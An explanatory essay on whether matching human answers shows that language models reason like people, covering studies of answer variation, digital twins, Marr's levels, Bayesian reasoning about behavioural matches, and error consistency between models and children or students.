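The table gives an example of each item type and the share of correct answers each rule predicts. "3 at peg 2" means three weights on the second peg from the centre.

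| Left side | Right side | Weight only | Weight, then distance | Guess if they conflict | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at peg 2 | 2 at peg 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 at peg 2 | 2 at peg 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 at peg 3 | 2 at peg 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 at peg 2 | 2 at peg 3 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 at peg 1 | 2 at peg 3 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 4 at peg 1 | 2 at peg 2 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

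Children who consider only weight get the fourth-row items right, since the heavier side does go down, while more advanced children, who know that distance matters too, have to guess. So a class's score on these items can fall because the children have learned that distance matters. A class can also get half of the third-row items right even if no child does, because half the children may follow the weight-only rule and the rest a better one.

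The method can only find rules that the researcher has thought of. For example, a child might add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. In the fifth row, this child would compare 3 + 1 with 2 + 3 and correctly predict that the right side will go down. Adding gives the wrong answer only in the last row, where the child would compare 5 with 4 and predict that the left side will go down. Without items like the last one, the researcher would conclude that the child multiplies.

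The same method would distinguish the people from the model in the analogy example. A researcher who labels respondents relational or associative when at least nine of their ten answers are of that type could classify all 100 people but only about 5% of the model's runs.

### How little a model's answers vary

Current models often barely vary their answers, whereas a model that tossed a weighted coin on every item would. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) tested this on 210 everyday inferences in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. Each item describes a situation, such as a highway accident, and a possible effect, such as worse traffic than usual, and asks how likely the effect is on a scale from 0 to 100. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item. Eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, each answered every item 30 times.

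People's ratings of an item usually spread out around a single peak. The models' ratings almost never varied as much, and Gemini 3's varied less than people's on all 210 items. Kamath and colleagues tried to widen the spread by raising the temperature, but the models often began producing endless random tokens before they reached human levels of variation. Giving each run a different persona, such as a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit, helped only a little. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 typically gave the same number all 30 times. It also skipped the intermediate steps almost every time, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

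But the 30 runs all come from one model, and one person's ratings of the same item might not vary much over 30 attempts either. The result is good evidence that repeated runs of one model cannot replace a varied group of people, but it doesn't show that a model varies less than a single person.

### Answers within one simulated respondent

A model could match the spread of human answers on every item and still combine its answers in ways that people don't. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, examined this with a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees had rated 68 statements about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. They gave 47 language models eleven facts about each of 100 of these employees, such as age, education and position, and had every model fill in the whole questionnaire as each employee.

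For comparison, they created artificial respondents much like the coin-tossing model, drawing each answer independently from the human answer frequencies for that item. On a scale from 0 to 1, these respondents scored 0.99 for matching the distribution of answers to each item and 0.00 for matching the correlations between items. Someone who looked only at the distributions would have taken them for an almost perfect sample of employees.

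The language models erred in the opposite direction. Across all pairs of items, the average correlation was 0.22 among people and 0.36 for the median model. A single dimension accounted for 28% of the variation in people's answers and 49% in the median model's. Simulated employees who were positive about one thing tended to be positive about everything, more so than real employees. This may be partly because each model wrote all 68 answers in one text, so earlier answers could influence later ones.

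Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 "decision models", a new class of language model that returns a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of text. The researcher has to turn those probabilities into an answer, for example by rounding the average or drawing a point at random. Random draws brought all 14 models closer to the human distributions but made them all worse at reproducing the human correlations. For a model called Jev 1.13, the distribution score rose from 0.77 to 0.91 while the correlation score fell from 0.66 to 0.35. Reporting only the distribution score would make the change look like a pure improvement.

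### Predicting individuals and predicting groups

Eleven facts may be too few to simulate a person. In the Lithuanian survey, even a regression fitted to the same facts for 163 other real employees predicted individual answers only 1% better than the overall answer frequencies did. Researchers have therefore built "digital twins", language models that are given a great deal of information about one person and then answer as that person.

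In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a digital twin of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes in total. The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which is roughly the error to expect from averaging the answers of ten randomly chosen people.

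The twins did poorly as copies of individuals. Their answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only 0.20 on average. The researchers also calculated an accuracy score, which is one minus the average error as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, simulations given only demographic facts scored 0.746, simulations given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

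Detailed information improved the correlation, which was 0.145 with demographic facts alone. Accuracy can stay the same even when the correlation improves, because correlation doesn't measure whether answers are too high or too low overall. In Peng and colleagues' example, two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predicting 3 and 5 is no more accurate than predicting 3 for both, but it puts the two people in the right order.

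What a correlation shows also depends on whether it is computed across people or across questions. Peng and colleagues correlated across people for each question, to test whether the twins' answers distinguished one person from another. They point out that the first version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported much higher correlations, but computed them across questions for each person. Nearly everyone agrees with some survey statements more strongly than with others, so a program that predicted the same typical answers for everyone could score well across questions without distinguishing between people.

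The current version of Park and colleagues' study gives more encouraging results for individuals. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had them fill in surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, in the role of each participant. Given both the interview and the survey answers, it chose the same option as the participant 72.8% of the time. Given only demographic facts, it did so 60.4% of the time, hardly better than the 59.3% from always choosing the sample's most common answer. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later.

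The richer information also lowered the average correlation between items from 0.36 to 0.21, closer to the 0.12 found among people. But it did not help with games played for real money, where the simulations predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because Park and colleagues' new questions were closer to what the model already had. They removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. Peng and colleagues tested a wider range of outcomes, including newly designed experiments. A newer model alone would probably not have closed the gap, since Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the results remained modest.

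### What counts as one participant

Researchers have not settled whether a run, a persona or a whole model corresponds to one human participant. The choice affects the sample size and what counts as the same respondent.

If a researcher sends each item in a fresh prompt, 100 runs cannot be treated as 100 participants, because nothing links the seventh answer to one item with the seventh answer to another. One could shuffle the answers among the "respondents" without losing any information. The 52% in the 60/40 example would then follow from the design of the experiment, since separate prompts cannot make a run stick to one strategy. If all the items are in one prompt, the answers in a run are linked, but the model might be consistent only because it continues the pattern of its earlier answers.

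A persona links a simulated respondent's answers across separate prompts because each prompt includes the same description. The differences between respondents then depend on what the researcher put in the descriptions and how the model interprets them. Park and colleagues used a useful check on whether a persona adds anything to the bare model, comparing each simulation's answers with those of the real person and those of a simulation given no personal information. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the person on 61% of answers and with the generic simulation on 75%. Simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the person on 73% and with the generic simulation on 64%, so only these richer simulations resembled the person more than the generic model.

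If the whole model counts as one participant, running it again is like retesting the same person. Claude Opus 4.6's 30 identical answers then show that it is very consistent, and the natural comparison is with how often people repeat their own answers. A group requires several models. When Kamath and colleagues pooled the answers of their eight models, the pooled answers were closer to the human distributions than those of the single models, though a new group of people came closer still. Eight is a small sample, and the models are less independent than eight strangers because their developers train them on much of the same text.

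## From matching answers to matching mechanisms: the argument and its objections

Suppose a researcher has picked a sensible measure, kept track of which answers came from the same respondent, and still finds a close behavioural match. The argument that the model therefore reasons like people goes as follows:

1. People give these answers because they use mechanism M.
2. The model gives the same answers.
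3. So the model probably uses M too.

On the chicken item, M might consist of working out that a horse lives in a stable and then looking for where a chicken lives.

Psychologists can be wrong about the first premise for a long time, as they were about children's addition before Siegler's study. A program that always counted up from the larger number would have matched the children's average solution times. A psychologist at the time could have wrongly concluded from this match that the children always counted that way too.

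The second premise covers only the conditions that the researcher tested. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagines a mysterious box with a wire that carries single and double pulses. The double pulse comes before the single one, except after a certain longer signal, when the order flips. A program that reproduces this pattern would be easy to write but would reveal almost nothing about the box. The box is transmitting English in Morse code. A double pulse is "i", a single pulse is "e" and the longer signal is "c", so the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box switched to German, the pattern would disappear, but the program would still produce it.

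### Weak and strong equivalence

The conclusion depends on what counts as using the same mechanism. Pylyshyn calls two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same steps, built from the same basic operations. He gives the example of arithmetic, which computers do in binary with different operations from those taught at school. A calculator and a careful pupil are therefore only weakly equivalent on sums.

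The vision scientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. As McClamrock (1991) notes in *Marr's Three Levels*, Pylyshyn and several textbooks use much the same three levels under other names, although McClamrock finds the usual way of drawing them misleading. On the chicken item they look like this:

| Marr's level | What it describes | A child | A language model |
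|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem the system solves | Find what stands to the chicken as the stable stands to the horse | The same problem, if its answers match on enough items |
| Algorithmic | The representations and steps | Perhaps "lives in", applied to the chicken | Perhaps the same, perhaps word association |
| Implementational | The physical parts | Neurons | Computer chips |

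A behavioural match is evidence about the top row, but the claim that the model reasons like a child is about the middle row. Hardly anyone claims a match in the bottom row, where Shah and Varma locate the main architectural difference between brains and language models.

LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field* adds a fourth level, the architecture, between the algorithm and the physical parts. The basic operations belong at this level, and it matters for strong equivalence. A child and a model might both apply "lives in" to the chicken, but the child has to hold the horse and the stable in a limited working memory, while the model can use every token of the prompt at each step.

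No one can expect a model to match people in every respect. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) cites Pylyshyn's remark that a model with no restrictions could be any machine that gives the right outputs, while a model with every possible restriction would be a whole human being. A researcher who writes that a model "reasons like children" therefore has to specify which features of children's reasoning it shares.

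Da Pelo and colleagues use "ascription fallacy" to mean conflating human-level performance with human-like mechanisms, and then explaining a system's outputs with theories that explain human responses. For example, if a model answers "egg" as often as four-year-olds do, a researcher might write that it has yet to move from association to relations. That theory of how children develop may be irrelevant to the model, even if it is true of children.

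To avoid the fallacy, Da Pelo and colleagues propose scoring a model's structure separately from its performance. The researcher takes a theory of how people do the task, lists the mechanisms the theory requires, and gives the model points for each one it implements, weighted by importance. A model that gets the right results some other way earns no structural points. The procedure is clear but needs a correct theory of the human mechanism, so any doubts about the first premise also apply here.

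### A table of children's answers

A lookup table is the extreme case of weak equivalence. A program could store 200 analogies with the answers that 100 children gave to each, and respond to each analogy by picking one of its 100 answers at random. Over enough runs, it would match the children's response proportions on every item, so comparing those proportions with a distance measure or correlation would show no difference. If the program instead picked one child at random and gave all of that child's answers, it would also reproduce the answer patterns of individual strategies, which group averages conceal.

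Nothing in the program relates a horse to a stable. But its table contains these answers only because the children reasoned as they did. The children's mechanism therefore explains why the program's answers match theirs, even though the program does not use that mechanism.

A lookup table fails on any analogy it does not contain. A vocabulary of only 1,000 nouns allows nearly a billion questions of the form "A is to B as C is to ...?", too many to ask 100 children. So a system that gives human-like answers to new analogies is not a plain lookup table. However, this rules out only the simplest alternative. A slightly better program could find the stored analogy with the most similar words and adapt its answer, still without representing any relation.

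### How much a match should change a belief

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) examined how researchers infer a model's mechanism from its fit to human data. Researchers often argue that if a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do, and that this model correlates with human data, so it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin contend that researchers do not believe the first premise. If they did, they would also have to infer that a model that does not do what humans do cannot correlate with human data. Yet when networks that agree well with people on ordinary photographs label an obvious panda a gibbon after invisible changes to the pixels, researchers usually try to improve the network without giving up the claim that it resembles human vision.

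Researchers can defend the claim that if a model reasons as people do, its responses will correlate with human data. Concluding from such a correlation that the model reasons as people do is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin compare a clockwork clock with a digital one. Both can show the same time all day, but nobody can learn how the clockwork one's gears work by opening the digital one.

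The word "probably" in the conclusion makes a difference, though. If it has rained, the grass is wet. It doesn't follow from wet grass that it has rained, but wet grass does make rain more likely, and how much more depends on how often the sprinkler runs. Let $p$ be the probability, before the experiment, that the model shares the human mechanism. Let $a$ be the probability of a match if it does, and $b$ the probability of a match if it doesn't. Then Bayes' theorem gives

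$$P(\text{shared} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

As an invented example, suppose the prior $p$ is 20% and $a$ is 0.9. If $b$ is 0.6, a match raises the probability of a shared mechanism to 0.18/0.66, or 27%. If $b$ is 0.1, it rises to 0.18/0.26, or 69%. The likelihood ratio, $a/b$, is 1.5 in the first case and 9 in the second. The argument is weak when $b$ is high. Even if a shared mechanism guaranteed a match, so that $a$ was 1, the first result would rise only to 29%. To learn much from a match, a researcher needs an experiment in which models with other mechanisms would probably fail to match the human responses.

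Roberts and Pashler made a similar point about psychological theories with adjustable constants in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000). They argue that a good fit means little unless the reader also knows which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether those outcomes were likely in the first place. They could find no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

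Suppose a theory predicts that between 55% and 65% of children will answer an analogy relationally, and 60% do. If ten children took part, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with theories predicting 35% or 85%. With 1,000 children, the margin is 3 points, and the result rules those theories out. But if every serious theory predicts between 55% and 65%, the result still does not favour one over another.

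*Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (Vanpaemel, 2020) likewise requires a test that the theory could plausibly have failed. GPT-3's twelve human-like answers out of twelve do not meet this requirement. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives the general rule that agreement is poor evidence for a claim if the method was practically incapable of finding the claim's flaws.

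It is hard to work out which patterns of human responses a language model could not have fitted, because it has billions of adjustable parameters and the experimenter can also change the prompt and the temperature. Guest and Martin quote the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who warned in 1988 that a single neural network, of a kind much smaller than language models, could simulate results that imply mutually exclusive psychological processes.

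Training on human text also makes $b$ large. Developers train a model to predict what people wrote, using whatever patterns reduce the error. The text mentions chickens near coops and near eggs, contains people's arguments and usual mistakes, and sometimes includes the experiment's own items. A model could learn how people tend to answer without learning what led them to those answers. If a system that had never processed human text reproduced the children's proportions, including their mistakes, the match would be much harder to explain without a shared mechanism.

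If developers train a model directly on people's answers to experiments, $b$ gets close to 1 for experiments of the same kind. Da Pelo and colleagues raise this objection to Centaur, a language model trained this way. They argue that a good fit is unsurprising when agreement with people was the training target.

Training on human text could also be a good reason to start with a prior above 20% for a shared mechanism. The text people write depends on how they think, so a model that predicts it well may have had to learn some of the same steps. But we would have this reason before running the experiment, and the match would still add little to it.

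### In defence of the inference

Psychologists cannot directly observe the mechanisms of human reasoning, so they infer them from behaviour. Siegler assigned each child a rule based only on the child's predictions about a balance scale, and psychologists base much of what they believe about reasoning on answers, errors and solution times. An objection to inferring any mechanism from behaviour would therefore apply to children as well as language models.

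The reply is correct, but psychologists start with far more confidence about a second child than about a model, because two children have the same kind of brain and a broadly similar upbringing. If the prior is 95%, and $a$ and $b$ are 0.9 and 0.6 as before, a match raises it to 97%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. Siegler also chose items on which different rules gave different answers, which is a way of making $b$ small.

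Matches on many different experiments can make up for a low prior probability that a model and people share a mechanism. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) are sceptical of claims that networks resemble people, but they accept that far fewer mechanisms can explain many different findings than can explain one. If a model matches people on five independent experiments, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, the probability of a shared mechanism rises from 20% to 65%. Precise matches are also stronger evidence because fewer systems would produce them. Many systems would give mostly relational answers, but few would match children by giving them 60% of the time on one item and 85% on the next.

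The five results may not be independent. A model that has learned from text how people usually answer may match on all five experiments for that reason alone. If models of either kind tend to match on all five or on none, five matches provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 27%.

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a state counts as a belief or an inference because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Egan, in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, describes David Chalmers's version, on which having the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. Functionalism is a good answer to the objection that a model has no neurons. It gives less support to an inference from answers alone, because a mental state's role includes its relations to other mental states as well as to inputs and outputs. The lookup table has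 the right inputs and outputs but lacks the states in between. Da Pelo and colleagues complain that Centaur's proponents rely on a more radical functionalism, close to behaviourism, in which only the outputs matter.

We can also learn about people from a model that doesn't replicate them. Suppose a theorist argues that no learner could solve new analogies without having seen and handled objects. A model that solved them after training only on text would refute this, whatever its mechanism. Pylyshyn similarly uses computers as an existence proof that a system can obey physical laws and still behave as it does because of what its symbols represent. Guest and Martin also accept neural networks as useful proofs of concept. But an existence proof applies only to learners with similar input, and Shah and Varma point out that language models train on far more words than a child encounters.

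### Performance and competence

Different answers can come from the same mechanism, too. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows, the internal rules and states that explain an ability, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has slipped.

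When psychologists show babies objects that seem to float without support, the babies stare longer than at objects resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and drop their toys because they can't control their hands well. Allowing for such limits can also confirm that two learners differ. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

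Firestone recommends the same care with machines and describes three ways to do so. One is to give the machine human limits. Engineers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people notice no change, but a network classifies it as a dog. When researchers put a simulated retina in front of the networks, the alterations that still caused errors also made the cat look more like a dog to people.

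Another way to make the comparison fairer is to give people the machine's limits. Some networks label patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd than it seems because they have to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance.

The third is to fit the task to each system. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly once the piece shrinks below a critical size. Networks' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually in tests where researchers selected the pieces using human viewers. When researchers selected pieces for the network instead, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

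Nine image networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task trivial. Neither eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain the gap, so Firestone takes it as a real difference between those networks and people.

Tests of language models require the same care. Two older models in the study by Johnson and colleagues could not follow multiple-choice instructions. Counting them as failing at analogy would have been like concluding that babies know nothing about gravity because they drop toys.

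In the formula, an awkward format lowers $a$. With the original values of $a$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.6, a mismatch reduces the probability of a shared mechanism from 20% to 6%. If the format often hides what the model can do, so that $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.4, a mismatch reduces it only to 17%.

Helping a model too much can make its answers match people's even when its mechanism is different. Suppose such a model has a 10% chance of matching people under any one prompt. If the prompts are independent, a researcher who tries ten and reports the best one has a 65% chance of finding a match.

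Critics can also be unfair by comparing a machine with an idealised person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. Firestone has a related complaint about Brain-Score, a set of tests that rates image networks by how well they predict the brain activity and behaviour of people and monkeys. A small child has a human brain but would almost certainly get a low behavioural score.

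### The dispute over models of vision

Bowers and colleagues also directed much of their criticism at Brain-Score. Many vision scientists had called deep neural networks the best available models of how people recognise objects. According to Bowers and colleagues, these scientists relied on three kinds of evidence: the networks classify photographs more accurately than other models, and they best predict both which mistakes people make and how the brain responds.

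Bowers and colleagues object that such tests, which they call prediction-based experiments, do not show why the predictions succeed. Pictures of faces, for example, resemble one another in shape, colour and texture, so a network that relied on texture could predict the responses of people who relied on shape. Bowers and colleagues contrast these tests with controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one thing at a time, for instance by showing the same objects as photographs and as line drawings. One study in Brain-Score varied its images in this way, but Brain-Score averaged the results over all conditions, which hid the effect of each change.

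Bowers and colleagues argue that the best evidence for a model is that it passes experiments it would probably fail if it were wrong. They reviewed a wide range of psychological findings about vision and concluded that the networks accounted for almost none of them.

In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without producing alternatives, and that testing one phenomenon at a time fragments the field. They want researchers to add new comparisons to a shared public set of tests. Comparing models on the same tests is a sensible way to find the best one available, but that model may still work quite differently from a person.

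Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* that a network is a way of expressing a hypothesis, so the failure of one network refutes only that hypothesis. The same reasoning also limits what successes can show. If some network could express almost any hypothesis about vision, finding one that fits is not evidence for networks in general.

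Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, take a position between the two sides. They agree that some "best model" claims were exaggerated, and they want models to provide explanations as well as predictions. But they warn against treating current failures as permanent, because networks change quickly.

An experiment that Firestone describes gives some support to both sides. Shown a picture of a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, people called it a cat, but most image networks called it an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture was useless for telling objects apart, those networks began to go by shape. As Bowers and colleagues would expect, networks with ordinary training did not recognise objects the way people do. But the cause was the training rather than a fixed limit of the networks, as Wichmann and colleagues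 would expect. Researchers needed pictures that set shape against texture to find this out. A language model's average correlation with people across many psychology experiments could hide a similar difference, even if every experiment was well controlled.

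## Shared errors as evidence of shared reasoning

If a child and a model both answer the chicken item with "coop", we learn little about how either of them reached that answer, because every method that solves the item produces it. We learn more if both answer "egg", because an analogy has many wrong answers and different faulty methods will often produce different ones.

Shared errors can be much stronger evidence of shared reasoning than shared correct answers, as Bayes' theorem shows. Suppose a child and a model both answer an item incorrectly, and it has four wrong options. If the same mechanism produced both errors, they will have chosen the same option. Otherwise, if the four options are equally tempting, they will match a quarter of the time. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and three matches on separate items would raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 20% to 94%.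 When two solvers who both know the material give the right answer, the ratio is close to 1, so even a long run of matches adds little. Real wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so errors match more often by chance and each match is weaker evidence.

### Error consistency

Two solvers who are usually right will agree on most items whatever methods they use, so a researcher who counts shared errors has to allow for chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a standard statistic called Cohen's kappa to do this, and named the result error consistency. The researcher marks every answer right or wrong and finds $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of items on which both solvers are right or both are wrong. If the solvers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and err independently, the expected share is

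$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest amount possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a model and a child each solve 80 of 100 analogies. By chance, both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. If they agree on 84, $\kappa$ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, and they have failed 12 of the same items instead of the expected 4.

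Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret $\kappa$ as a rate of copying. When two solvers are equally accurate, $\kappa$ equals the share of items on which one would have to copy the other's result to match their observed agreement, if it answered independently on the rest. So we would expect a $\kappa$ of 0.5 if the model copied the child's successes and failures on half of the items.

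The formula counts shared successes as well as shared errors. But *Beyond accuracy* notes in an appendix that accurate solvers agree on most items anyway, so the few items they get wrong are the most informative.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image-recognition networks, using 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, like the cat with an elephant's skin. Pairs of people had an average $\kappa$ of 0.33. It was only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, and also 0.07 between people and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain that had achieved a record result on Brain-Score. But the two networks had a $\kappa$ of 0.71 with each other, so they failed on much the same pictures.

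Geirhos and colleagues regard consistent errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, since different algorithms can give the same outputs. The errors need not match perfectly, though, because people also make careless mistakes. Two children who use the same strategy but misread different items would have a $\kappa$ well below 1. The $\kappa$ of 0.07 should therefore be compared with the 0.33 between people, and it is still very low by that standard.

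Error consistency also drops when one solver is more accurate than the other. On Hagendorff and colleagues' trick sums, people were right 38% of the time and ChatGPT-4 was right 96% of the time. If the model failed only sums that a person who scored 38% also failed, the two would agree on 42% of the sums, against 39% expected by chance, and $\kappa$ would be 0.05. A low $\kappa$ in such a case reflects the difference in accuracy and is not evidence of different strategies.

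Klein and colleagues therefore recommend items on which the solvers score about 75%, and no more than 90%. They also suggest at least 1,000 trials per solver, because with 400 the 95% confidence interval for $\kappa$ is about 0.2 wide. When they added intervals to a published ranking of 52 image networks, every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours, but the gap between networks and people remained.

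### Children's wrong answers to analogies

Error consistency treats the wrong answers "egg" and "tractor" alike. To find out whether two solvers make the same mistake, a researcher has to compare the options they chose. Johnson and colleagues did this in their study of Dutch schoolchildren, after testing whether the models were solving the analogies by association.

The study used data from 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 on 872 analogies, tested eight models on the same analogies, and also recruited 120 adults. The analysis covered 855 analogies, after 17 were removed for faults such as having more than one correct answer. Each analogy had five answer options, all related to its third word, as both "coop" and "egg" are related to "chicken".

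To test for association, the researchers left out the first pair of words (horse and stable) and asked only "chicken is to ...?". A solver that still picks the right option did not need the first pair. For each model, the researchers then removed the items it had solved this way and compared it with the children on the rest. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Full analogy | Third word only | Full analogy, remaining items | 7-year-olds, same items | 12-year-olds, same items |
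|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 60% | 80% | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% | 15% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% | 10% | 40% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% | 21% | 49% |
| XLM-V | 59% | 28% | 51% | 24% | 55% |
| Command-R | 57% | 42% | 50% | 23% | 53% |
| RobBERT | 56% | 29% | 51% | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-3 | 55% | 31% | 47% | 24% | 52% |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do. The second column is only limited evidence for this. Guessing among five options gives 20%, so the three models that scored near 30% got little from the third word alone. Adults solved 57% of the items from the third word alone, about as many as the best models. Someone who can solve an item by association may still use the relation when given the whole analogy.

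The remaining items are a better test, because on many of them association leads to a wrong option. On the items left after filtering for Gemini, 7-year-olds were right only 10% of the time, half the guessing rate, as we would expect if they chose the word that best fitted "chicken". Gemini was right on 73% of these items. The three strongest models therefore cannot have been answering as the 7-year-olds did, at least on these items.

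Filtering also barely changed the models' apparent age. Their accuracy fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, but the children found these items harder too. The three strongest models still scored far above the 12-year-olds, Aya scored slightly above them, and the other four scored between the 11-year-olds and the 12-year-olds.

Children and most of the models did worse on analogies when the two pairs of words were far apart in meaning, and when a wrong option was more closely associated with the third word than the right one was. Only Claude showed neither effect. A researcher comparing item difficulty for children and the other models would probably have found a fairly strong correlation.

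The models' wrong answers, however, resembled those of other models, especially ones with a similar design, much more than they resembled the children's. For the items each model got wrong, Johnson and colleagues compared its choice with the wrong option that most children had chosen, using Cohen's kappa on the options themselves. Gemini's and GPT-4o's mistakes were somewhat similar to the adults', but only about four adults had answered each item.

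This is reasonable evidence that the models and the children were doing different things, and the correlation with difficulty would not have revealed this difference. The evidence would be stronger with a human ceiling for the wrong answers. If two groups of children often differed in their most common wrong answer to the same item, we could not expect a model to match either group closely.

### Students' favourite wrong options

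Teachers call the wrong options in a multiple-choice question distractors, and good ones reflect mistakes that students make. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 questions in subjects from mathematics to reading comprehension. Each had four options and answers from at least 50 students, who were right 60.5% of the time on average. The researchers tested models from the Qwen and LLaMA families with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

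The researchers obtained each model's answer in two ways. In the index-based method, they gave the model the question with all four options and compared the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. In the text-based method, they gave the model only the question and compared the probabilities it assigned to the wording of each option.

When the smallest and largest Qwen models answer incorrectly, they tend to choose the wrong answer that students choose most often. With the index-based method, the smallest model got 1,781 questions wrong and chose the students' most common distractor on 51.6% of them. The largest got 435 wrong and chose that distractor on 59.3%. Random choice among three distractors would give 33.3%.

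Students who answer wrongly do not always choose the most common distractor. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three distractors, so 46% of those who are wrong choose the most common one. A model that made mistakes in the same proportions as students would therefore score 46% on this question, while a model that always chose the most common distractor would score 100%. A model that scores above the students' own rate predicts the class's most common mistake better than a classmate's mistake does. That could be useful to someone writing a test, but it does not make the model more like a student.

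The researchers also computed an alignment score, which divides the share of students who chose the model's distractor by the share who chose the most popular one. In the same example, a model that picked the second distractor would score 20/30, or 0.67. The models averaged between 0.73 and 0.80 with the index-based method. Even random choice among the three distractors in the example would average 0.72.

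The comparison between small and large models is also less direct than it seems, because the large model's 435 errors fall on a different set of questions. These questions may have one unusually tempting distractor. Some may have a mistake in the answer key, in which case the model and the best students would both be marked wrong for choosing the correct answer.

The text-based method gave much weaker results. The smallest Qwen model chose the students' most common wrong answer on 39.0% of its errors, and the largest on 42.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the index-based method works better because students also compare the options side by side. That is plausible, but the same model looks much more or less like a student depending on how the researcher extracts its answer.

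### When beliefs interfere with logic

Adults' reasoning errors are better understood than the distractors schoolchildren choose, because psychologists have studied some of these errors for half a century. One of the most reliable is the content effect, in which people answer problems with the same logical form differently depending on the subject matter. For example, when told that all students read and that some people who read write essays, many people will accept that some students must write essays. But when the second premise is that some people who read are professors, few will accept that some students must be professors. Both arguments have the same form, and both are invalid, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not be students.

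Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. They wrote new problems to avoid contamination and gave the same problems to people and models. On simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models were nearly always right, and neither showed a significant content effect in accuracy. On arguments like the one about students, people and every model were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. Both people and models were especially prone to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

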